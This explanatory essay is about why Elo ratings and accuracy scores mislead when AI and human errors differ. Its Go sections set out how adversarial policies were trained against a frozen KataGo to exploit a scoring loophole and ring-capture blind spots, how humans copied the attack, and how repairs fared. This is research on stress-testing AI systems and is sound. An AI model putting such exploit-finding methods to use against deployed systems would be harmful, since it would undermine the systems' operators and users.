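# Why human-equivalent scores mislead when AI and human errors differ

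## How one rating compares players, and where it can fail

People usually compare AI systems with humans by a single number. In games, the number is a rating calculated from wins, draws and losses. In exams, image recognition and medicine, it is more often accuracy, the share of questions or cases that a person or system gets right. People call an AI system "human-level" if its number equals that of some human comparison group, and "superhuman" if its number is higher. Ratings and accuracy are both averages, so two players can have the same average but make different mistakes.

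Suppose that two chess players each score 70 points from 100 games against the members of one club, with a point for a win and half a point for a draw. The first is a program that never changes how it plays. It wins 45 games, draws 50 and loses 5, all in the same type of position. The second is a woman who wins 65, draws 10 and loses 25. She blunders far more often than the program, in all sorts of positions, but she works out what each opponent handles badly and steers the game toward it. Then one member studies the program's 5 losses, sees what they have in common, and learns to reach that type of position in half of his games against it. He wins those games, and the program's score against him drops to about 35%. Studying the woman's 25 losses would help him much less, since they have little in common and she changes her play after a defeat.

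These two players have different error profiles. An error profile describes where, how often and how badly a player goes wrong, rather than the player's average result. They also differ in adaptivity, the ability to change how they play in response to a particular opponent or new information. The club is their opponent pool, the set of players against whom they earned their scores.

In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is how much it loses on average to the opponent best suited to beat it, compared with what an equilibrium strategy would get. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. It is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that what one side wins, the other loses. Picking each of the three at random, a third of the time each, is an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. A player who picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each,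 can be beaten by an opponent who always picks paper. That opponent wins half the games, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average net gain of one win every four games. The exploitability of the rock-heavy strategy is therefore a quarter of a win per game.

### The Elo formula and its assumption

The best-known rating is the one that Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised for chess around 1960. It has since spread to Go, tennis, video games and comparisons of language models. If player A has the rating R_A and player B the rating R_B, then A's expected score against B is

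1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.50, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 points 0.76 and 400 points 0.91. The 400 is a convenience. According to University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of players. Elo wanted that gap to stand for a score of about 75%, and putting twice 200 in the formula very nearly achieves it.

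After a game, each player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between their actual and expected scores. With the constant at 32, a player who beats someone rated 200 points lower gains about 8 points, but would drop about 24 by losing.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a rating has no meaning outside the pool that produced it. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, could anchor ratings for the board game Hex by setting perfect play to zero, because a program exists that plays perfectly on small boards. Chess and Go have no such anchor. According to ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook*, chess engines earn their ratings only in games against other computers. The Computer Chess Index (2026) enters engines both in controlled engine matches and on the public server Lichess,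 and its maintainers warn that the two scales are not directly comparable. The formula therefore does not support treating an engine rated 3,500 on an engine list as 700 points stronger than a grandmaster rated 2,800 on the human list.

The formula also assumes that rating gaps add. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B is rated 200 above C, then A must be rated 400 above C. This means that odds (wins divided by losses) multiply, so if B beats C three games to one, a player who beats B three games to one should beat C nine games to one. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) call this "transitivity of odds" and show that the statistical model behind Elo follows from it.

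Plain transitivity is a weaker condition. Results are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C by any margin, where "beats" means winning more than half the games. They are non-transitive, or form a cycle, when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating, so it predicts an even contest between any two of them even though the winner is certain.

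Elo can rank players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of three-player games where this happens. For example, suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 has the advantage over both opponents, but after 100 games of each pairing, player 1 has 110 wins and player 2 has 45 + 95 = 140, so Elo ranks player 2 first. For a given schedule, the fitted ratings depend only on each player's total wins, not on whom they beat.

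### A machine, a human and a specialist

A single rating misleads more when results form a cycle. Suppose a machine M beats a human H in 90% of games, H beats a specialist S in 95%, and S, who has prepared to beat M but is otherwise weak, beats M in 95%. With no draws, M's odds against H are 9 to 1, and H's odds against S are 19 to 1. Under a single rating, these odds multiply to 171 to 1, so the first two results predict that M beats S in 99.4% of games, but M actually wins 5%.

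Including the third pairing in the calculation does not fix the problem. With 100 games of each pairing, M has 95 wins, S has 100 and H has 105. Elo ratings fitted to these results put H first, with S about 12 points and M about 23 points below H. These ratings imply that every match-up is nearly even, but all three are lopsided. For example, H is rated slightly above M but loses 90 of their 100 games.

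When the gaps don't add, the final ratings also depend on who plays whom, however many games are played. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves this by removing pairings until the players form a chain, and the same method works for M, H and S. In the table, the schedule changes but the win probabilities stay the same, and the lowest-rated player has a rating of zero.

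| Games played | M | H | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairings equally often | 0 | 23 | 12 |
| Only M–H and H–S | 893 | 512 | 0 |
| Only H–S and S–M | 0 | 1,023 | 512 |
| Only S–M and M–H | 382 | 0 | 893 |
| 90% M–H, 5% H–S, 5% S–M | 320 | 0 | 160 |

Each of the three players ranks first under some schedule. The last row shows the ratings when M has played mostly ordinary opponents and few who prepared specially for it. M is then rated 160 points above S, which should mean that M wins about 72% of their games. The same pattern has occurred in Go, where an AI that outplays professionals loses to a player that amateurs can beat.

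Such an effect can arise without a rigged schedule. Balduzzi and colleagues show that adding a second copy of one player to a three-way cycle raises the rating of whoever beats that player. They also discuss a cycle among real Go programs, involving two versions of AlphaGo and a third program called Zen. One AlphaGo version relied on a network that evaluates positions, the other on a network that proposes moves. The evaluating version won 70% of its games against the move-proposing version, which won essentially all of its games against Zen, and Zen won 60% against the evaluating version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of those three pairings.

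Still, Elo predicts results fairly well on average. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the model behind it on eight sets of results, including online chess and Go, professional tennis, StarCraft and human votes between language models. The model failed the statistical test on all eight. Yet in most of them Elo, or a close relative with one strength number per player, predicted the next result better than systems that allow for cycles. They attribute this to sparse data. A chess player in their set had about 125 games in a population of 185,000, far too few to learn much about particular pairings. In the card game Hearthstone, where the set had only 27 competitors with thousands of games each, the systems that allow for cycles predicted better. So a rating can predict results well against the usual pool of opponents but very badly against one particular opponent.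 M's rating would work well in a pool where S rarely appeared.

### From opponents to questions

A test score has much the same structure as a rating. Testing specialists often use the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Apart from the units, this is Elo's formula with the question as the opponent. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a contest in which language models set one another mathematics problems, accordingly treats each attempt as a match between a solver and a problem. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth make the reverse comparison, treating a game against someone as a test whose difficulty equals that person's strength. When everybody answers the same questions, the Rasch model ranks them by their number of correct answers, just as total wins determine the ranking in a tournament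 where everyone plays everyone else equally often.

The Rasch model assumes that the abler of two test-takers has the better chance on every question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample from 5,761 reasoning questions. Two language models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, got 64.97% and 64.85% right, a difference of seven answers. OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug did better on logical deductions about three objects. Either model would have won clearly if the test had included more of the type of question it did better on.

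Test designers check for a related fault among people called differential item functioning, in which test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering the same question correctly. There is reason to expect the same fault between people and language models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that language models used as stand-ins for human examinees preserve much of the human order of question difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

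When the test uses patients instead of questions, the comparison depends on the case mix, the proportions of different kinds of case. In an invented example, a test set has 80 common cases and 20 rare ones. A program gets 95% of the common cases and 50% of the rare ones right, which makes 76 + 10 = 86 correct. A doctor gets 87.5% of the common cases and 80% of the rare ones right, which makes 70 + 16 = 86. If both keep the same accuracy on each kind of case but move to a referral clinic where half the cases are rare, the program's overall accuracy falls to 72.5% and the doctor's to just under 84%.

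Balduzzi and colleagues tried something similar on a suite of Atari video games, where programs had passed the human baseline on average score. They took the results of 20 players (mostly programs, plus a human baseline and some trivial baselines) on 54 games. Instead of weighting the games equally, they set the weights through a contest in which one side picks the players and the other picks the games on which those players do worst. At equilibrium the human tied for first place with the best programs. The method gives the same score to every player who keeps a place at equilibrium, so the data showed only that the human was one of them. They took this as a sign that the suite leaned towards games that the programs of 2018 did well on. They concede that this is a harsh way of choosing games. A different set of programs would also have led to different weights.

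The analogy is looser in other respects. A test never matches questions against each other, so the circle of M, H and S cannot occur. Instead, one solver can be better on some questions and worse on others, as Luo and colleagues found. A rating also adjusts for the strength of the opponents, while a plain percentage does not adjust for the difficulty of the questions.

The larger difference is that opponents, unlike questions, can deliberately exploit a player's weakness. A clinic's case mix may drift towards the cases a program misses, but patients do not cause this on purpose. Anyone who knows the program's accuracy on each kind of case and the new proportions can calculate the new average as above, provided that the kinds are the right ones and performance within each stays the same. No such calculation from past games would have predicted the chess club member's results, because he sought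 out a fault that had appeared in 5 games out of 100 and made it appear in half of his own.

In MathDuels, which is part test and part game, each of 19 language models was told to write hard problems and then attempted the problems written by all the others. Of the problems written by the two newest models, 27.6% stumped at least one of the three best earlier solvers, compared with 8.0% of those written by the other 17 models. The two newest models were strong themselves and wrote for the whole field without studying any one opponent, so the gap is better evidence that they wrote harder problems than that they found a particular solver's weakness.

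## How common circular results are: theory and a billion chess games

The cycle of M, H and S is invented, and the one between Zen and two versions of AlphaGo involved only three programs. These examples show that cycles are possible, but not how common they are. In most sets of real results, stronger players generally beat weaker ones, but some pairings go against the ratings. To find out how common cycles are, researchers need to measure how much of each pattern a set of results contains.

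### Splitting results into ratings and a circular part

Balduzzi and colleagues do this with the logarithm of the odds in each pairing. On the Elo scale, the rating gap that exactly matches a pairing's odds is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of those odds. M's odds of 9 to 1 against H correspond to a gap of 381.7 points, and odds of 19 to 1 correspond to 511.5 points. A player's rating is the average of these gaps against everyone in the table, including a zero for the player's own entry. H is 511.5 points above S and 381.7 below M, so H's rating is (511.5 − 381.7 + 0)/3, or about +43. S's rating is 0 and M's is −43.

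The circular part is what remains after subtracting the gaps between these ratings from the gaps in the results.

| Pairing | Gap in the results | Gap between the ratings | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| M over H | 381.7 | −86.5 | 468.2 |
| H over S | 511.5 | 43.3 | 468.2 |
| S over M | 511.5 | 43.3 | 468.2 |

With three players, the circular part is the same size in each pairing because it equals the average gap around the circle. Even if all three had equal ratings, M would beat H, H would beat S and S would beat M about 94% of the time with a circular part of 468 points. The circular part accounts for 98% of the sum of the squared gaps, so the ratings explain almost nothing about these three players. A theorem from combinatorial Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics, shows that every table of log-odds can be split into ratings and a circular part in exactly one way.

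The Elo ratings in the previous section put H only 23 points above M. They differ from the ratings here because Elo matches each player's total wins, whereas this method averages log-odds, which give more weight to lopsided results. The two methods agree when the circular part is zero.

Balduzzi and colleagues use the split to extend Elo. Each player gets a rating and a position on a plane, and the prediction for a pairing depends on both. M, H and S, for example, would sit at equal distances around a circle. They tested this on eight Go programs (Zen and seven versions of AlphaGo). The overall error in the win probabilities fell from 0.85 with Elo to 0.35 with the extended system, which also picked the right favourite in all three pairings of the cycle. However, the extended system uses three numbers per player instead of one, so a closer fit is to be expected.

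Results can have a circular part above zero without containing a cycle. In the previous section's three-player example from Bertrand and colleagues, the circular part is about 170 points and favours player 3 over player 1. Player 1's rating lead of 205 points outweighs it, so there is no cycle.

Bertrand and colleagues propose a second number for each player, called consistency, to handle results like these, which are transitive but have rating gaps that do not add. Consistency multiplies the rating gap, so a consistent player beats weaker opponents more reliably but also loses more reliably to stronger ones. With this number, their method ranks the three players correctly.

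### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy share a common shape. The shape comes from stacking all the strategies for a game by strength, where a strategy is a complete rule for what to do in every position. The width of the stack at each height shows how many strategies of that strength beat one another in circles. Czarnecki and colleagues expect the stack to be narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle, where players of similar strength have different styles that counter one another, and narrow again near perfect play. A perfect strategy can't be part of a cycle because no strategy can beat it on average.

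They prove that very long cycles exist. Suppose each player can use their moves to send the other n bits of information while either side can still win or lose. Their Theorem 1 states that, for any pattern of wins, draws and losses among 2^n strategies, the game contains strategies that produce it. One such pattern is a cycle through all 2^n strategies.

The proof constructs strategies and gives each one a number. A player using one of them encodes its number in the opening moves, reads the opponent's number, and looks up the result for that pair in a table. Both players then play to produce that result. In Go, the order in which a player places stones on 180 points in one half of the board can encode about 1,000 bits. Either player can still resign afterwards, so both results remain possible. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, a number with 302 digits. For tic-tac-toe,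 the same theorem guarantees a cycle of only 47 strategies.

These strategies are weak, since their results depend on one player losing on purpose, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to play them. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the opponents a player might actually meet form cycles.

To study more realistic players, they tested nine games. Eight were small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each, they created about 1,000 players from standard search programs by varying how far ahead the programs searched and the random choices they made. Some of these players tried to lose. The ninth was StarCraft II, for which they used 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program.

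They measured the width of the stack by finding an equilibrium mix of all the players in a game. The players in that mix formed the top cluster, which they then removed before repeating the step with the rest. Rock, paper and scissors would all land in one cluster, while players whose results were fully transitive would each get their own. In all nine games, the clusters were largest among players of middling strength. Some games that theorists use did not have this shape, such as Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields.

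This is weaker evidence about the best players of full-sized games. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves and the deepest searches looked nine moves ahead, so the best players in that test were perfect. Nobody has a perfect player for chess or full-board Go. In StarCraft II, each new agent trained to beat earlier ones, and Czarnecki and colleagues warn that the shape may reflect AlphaStar's training more than the game. Cycles may also persist at high skill, as the Go program in the next section suggests.

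### A billion games between people

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the spinning top in human play. They collected over a billion games from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS), but analysed far fewer. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month, or 1.44 million a year, because the earliest month had only slightly more than 120,000.

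Most pairs of people on a chess server never play each other, so a table of results between individual players would be nearly empty. Sanjaya and colleagues therefore divided the rating scale into bands and treated each band as a single player. They took the average score of games between members of two bands as the result between those bands, with equal weight for each colour. They then sorted the bands into clusters, as Czarnecki and colleagues had done, and counted the three-way cycles that passed through each band.

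Both measures peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, in every year of Lichess games from 2013 to 2020 and in the FICS games from 2019. Most players' ratings also fall in this range. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players may get stuck there because they have to learn to beat so many different styles. But ratings could bunch in the middle without cycles, so the overlap is only weak evidence for their explanation.

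Grouping players by rating hides the interactions between styles that this explanation relies on. Suppose that, among players rated 1500, attackers tend to beat defenders, defenders beat players who trade pieces early, and those players beat attackers. All three kinds fall into the same band, so the analysis leaves out their results against one another and can only find cycles between bands.

The count can also find cycles that aren't real, because it treats any average score above 50% as a win. Neighbouring bands should score close to 50% against each other, so chance will reverse some results. Where the sample had no games between two bands, Sanjaya and colleagues entered the score that Elo predicts. Elo's predictions never form a cycle, and these gaps should be most common at the ends of the scale, where there are few players. Some of the narrowing at the top and bottom may therefore come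 from the filled-in scores.

The data could not show a cycle involving a machine because all the games were between people. The tests by Czarnecki and colleagues had the opposite limitation, since they used only programs. Results from one group may not apply to the other. Sanjaya and colleagues cite earlier research in which the chess engine Stockfish imitated weak human players poorly, even when its search depth was limited to match their strength.

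### Copies and votes among language models

Ratings of language models often come from votes. A person compares two models' answers to the same request, and the preferred model wins the "game". *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) identifies a problem with rankings that include several near-copies of one competitor, as might happen when a developer enters several versions of a model.

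In their example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, so there is no cycle. With a single B, fitted Elo ratings would predict that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction drops to 63.1%, although A still beats C 90% of the time. Each copy adds nearly even results for both A and C, which brings their ratings closer. As more copies are added, the prediction approaches 57%, the figure given by multiplying A's odds against B by B's odds against C.

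The model behind Elo also failed Tang, Wang and Jin's 2025 test on votes comparing language models. This is evidence that a single number per language model doesn't fit the votes, but it doesn't establish a cycle. The model behind Elo would also fail such a test on A, B and C, given enough games.

Votes can still produce cycles even if the models have a clear order on every kind of request. Suppose a third of users ask for code, a third for mathematics and a third for prose. From best to worst, the models rank X, Y, Z for code, Y, Z, X for mathematics, and Z, X, Y for prose. X then beats Y in two thirds of the votes, Y beats Z in two thirds, and Z beats X in two thirds. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox. The example is simplified, but Luo and colleagues compared OpenBuddy and Smaug in 2026 and found that models with nearly equal totals can be good at different kinds of question.

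This kind of cycle depends on what users ask for. If 60% of them wanted code and the rest split evenly between mathematics and prose, X would beat both Y and Z, and the cycle would disappear. Such a shift is more like a change in a clinic's mix of patients than an opponent exploiting a weakness.

Lanctot and colleagues recommend replacing Elo with methods from voting theory, treating each task or comparison as a voter. With their preferred method, maximal lotteries, adding copies of a model does not affect how the other models are rated. When the top models beat each other in a cycle, the method reports them as a group instead of ranking them.

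### Why skill usually decides, and when it doesn't

One could object that cycles matter little because most pairings are between players of clearly different skill. Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a short story by a writer on AI risk, makes this case through a club player, Mr. Humman, who believes top players all have different strengths and no single number can rank them. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master, who then beats him easily while playing two other games and editing an essay. Another character, Tessa, tells him that comparisons between clearly unequal players are "mostly transitive most of the time". She says this didn't have to be true, but it is why Elo ratings predict results.

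Bertrand and colleagues found some support for this in 4.7 million Lichess games between more than 40,000 strong players. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. StarCraft II looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. Few people play the same opponent 80 times, so these pairs are unusual, but their results are less noisy than those of pairs who have met once or twice.

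Splitting results into ratings and a circular part shows why skill usually decides who wins. Suppose a player's style costs them 50 rating points against a particular opponent. If the player is rated 400 points higher, their expected score only falls from 91% to 88%. If they are rated 20 points higher, it falls from 53% to 46%, and the opponent becomes the favourite.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's story accepts that skill will dominate between two players picked at random, but argues that style matters more between players selected for similar strength. The commenter expects more non-transitive pairings at the very highest level, where this selection is strongest, and notes that different players are best at classical chess, blitz and Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. This seems to conflict with the spinning top, which is narrow at high skill, but both could be right if the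 circular part shrinks towards the top and the rating gaps between the players who meet there shrink even faster.

Choosing opponents by rating can also affect the ratings. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan note that organisers often pair players with similar ratings to make games more interesting. Earlier research found that ratings may never settle under such a system. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the fact that final ratings depend on who plays whom when the gaps between players aren't additive.

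Opponents can also select themselves by preparing for one particular player. apriiori's blog post *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025), a reply to the story, describes how elite players study an upcoming opponent's favourite openings. They may choose a line that an engine rates 0.3 of a pawn worse if they expect the opponent to be unprepared for it. apriiori adds that someone could in principle memorise a line that wins against a given chess engine if the engine always repeats its moves. Having the engine choose some moves at random would make this impractical.

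The circular part matters between close rivals because their rating gap is small. A hostile opponent instead tries to make the circular part larger. S's 468-point advantage against M would overcome any rating lead smaller than that. Few players would find such an advantage by chance, but anyone who wants to beat M has a reason to look for one.

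## Go: an AI that outplays professionals and loses to a player amateurs can beat

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that they estimate is much stronger than any human. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that beginners beat it.

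In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

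Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength relative to people indirectly. They started from an older program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and added up rating gaps from games between programs. This put KataGo at about 4,500 when it examines 512 positions before each move (512 visits). The best human was rated 3,845 at the time. The method assumes that rating gaps add. Wang and colleagues state this assumption, and their own adversary violates it. Still, a margin of about 650 points leaves a lot of room for error, so KataGo would very probably beat any professional in a normal game.

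### Training against a frozen copy

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, KataGo uses both to search through ways the game might continue. The network learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself.

The adversary is the same kind of program as KataGo, with a much smaller network, and it started from random play. It always played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games, rather than against itself. It trained only on its own moves, since otherwise it would have learned to imitate KataGo. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it took the reply from KataGo's network. The researchers therefore had to be able to run that network on any position, but they did not need to see its weights.

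The adversary first trained against an early, weak version of KataGo, because it would have learned little from losing every game to a strong one. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version, and then to versions that used more and more search, up to 131,072 visits.

The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. The adversary secured one corner and scattered a few stones across KataGo's much larger area. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. KataGo lost most of its points because of the stray stones, which two human players would have agreed were dead. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, recall that some Go players doubted that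 this was a real exploit. The team then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a weakness unrelated to scoring. Using 600 visits per move, it won all 1,048 games against patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It won 97.3% against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, where a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

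### A ring of stones

An expert player on the team describes a typical game. The adversary's opening moves are so poor that KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passes 90% before move 10. From move 20, the adversary builds a small group in one quarter of the board that looks dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a closed ring. Starting at move 74, the adversary surrounds the ring from the outside over more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring and win by a huge margin with simple moves that someone who had played for only a few months might find. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the ring.

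In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Its search relies on the same estimates, which may be why more search helps so little. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, each the last position where it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

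David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 forum post about the research. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which information crosses the board only by passing from each point to its neighbours. A simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to the number it receives from one side and pass the total to the other. This works if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the count can keep circling and include the same liberties two or three times, so the group seems much safer than it is. Wu thought large rings matter in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training did little to push the network towards a better method.

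Wu was a little over 70% confident in this account. There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but kept their other important features, the misjudgement went away. KataGo's evaluation also changed drastically when Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone, which barely affected the real state of the game.

### Beginners beat the adversary, and people can copy it

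A Go novice on the research team beat the adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary then played over 2,300 games in a month on the public server KGS and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. In these games its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of a human's, but the researchers doubt that predicting human moves accurately would have helped it much.

The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a rating lead of about 620 points. Added to KataGo's estimated 4,500, this would put the adversary, a 17-kyu player, above 5,100 on a scale where the best human had 3,845. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, which forms a cycle like that of M, H and S. Under the spinning top hypothesis, we would expect few such cycles at this level of skill.

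In the invented example, the human and the specialist were different players, but in Go a human can learn the specialist's method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot that the team had no part in and that was the strongest bot on KGS at the time. He also won after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones, which are placed on the board before the game begins. With nine extra stones, a human professional would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

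The trained adversary did much worse than Pelrine against programs other than KataGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so many of its predictions must have been wrong. Even so, it won far more often than a player of its general strength should. A member of the team calculated in a comment on the forum post that a person who scored 3.5% against the world's best player would rank among the top 250. The adversary's wins also came from capturing rings, and other people have since used the method by hand against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The weakness therefore seems common to programs of this type, though the adversary had learned to exploit it in a way that fits KataGo.

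### Three attempted repairs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness.

Wu had already begun the first in December 2022, starting a small share of KataGo's training games (initially 0.08%, later a few tenths of a percent) from hand-picked positions with rings on the board. By May 2023 this had worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games to KataGo at only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the repaired network, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same with later networks and reached win rates of 65% against the December 2023 network and 75% against the May 2024 network.

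They also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. In their "gift attack," KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier board position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The second repair alternated defence and attack for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary, which trained against that final program, won 59% at 4,096 visits. Another adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, took only 5% as much computation to train as the program. It won 81%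 at 512 visits, but just 4% at 4,096. The repair also weakened KataGo in normal play, where the unrepaired version won 66% of its games against the repaired one.

The third repair replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained such a program from scratch, and it won two of three games against professionals. An adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Even the original adversary, without any new training, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Wu's explanation is therefore incomplete, since the convolutional design can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play. But their transformer had less than 3% of the training that KataGo's 2022 network had received, and they do not rule out that a much deeper one would be safe.

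This table of their results shows the compute used to train each adversary as a percentage of the compute used to train the program it attacks. They estimate a higher training compute for KataGo than Wang and colleagues did, so the original adversary's figure is 10% here instead of 14%.

| Program | Visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
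| KataGo, June 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

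The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. No adversary regained the earlier 97% win rate at 4,096 visits, and people may find the newer attacks harder to copy. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game in which Pelrine beats the December 2023 network when it plays without search. According to the site, though, the attack requires more precision as search increases, and people find this difficult to learn.

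In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of this work, Wu explained why each repair covered so little. Rings differ in their size, their eyes, their liberties and the state of the stones inside them, and these features combine into a huge number of situations. Self-play explores the equivalent situations without rings fairly well, but what the network learns there does not carry over to rings. Each adversary probably finds one or two of the resulting gaps, more or less by chance, and once it is winning, its training does not push it to find others.

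### Human robustness

Tseng and colleagues wanted a standard for a program's worst play rather than its average play. They call a system human-robust if it never fails in a way that an ordinarily skilled human would have avoided. Their test uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the program's decisions to such a human. The program fails if, at any point, the human would consistently and intentionally do substantially better without the benefit of hindsight.

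Under the definition, the observer chooses when the human steps in, because a person who had to choose would need either to foresee the program's blunders or to play better than it throughout. The word "consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes beginners who save a group only because they defend everything. The standard depends on a stated set of opponents, and replacing the ordinary player with a professional or a champion makes it stricter.

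None of the repaired programs met even the weakest version of the standard. An amateur who took over in time would almost always capture the stones inside the ring before the adversary could capture the ring. Read literally, the standard is strict, since a professional who overlooked an easy capture once would fail it too. But opponents cannot make a professional repeat that mistake in game after game, as the adversaries did with KataGo.

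### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has continued to improve. According to its training site, its strongest reliably rated network in mid-2026 had the same large design as a new model the site added that April. The ratings come from about two million games among KataGo networks, which may inflate them slightly, according to the site. Because the networks play each other, a blind spot they all share would not show up in the ratings unless one of them played to exploit it.

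KataGo adopted its own transformer design in the summer of 2026. In *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but gives no measurements. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not hold for the new networks. But the new design may not have solved the problem, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was also vulnerable.

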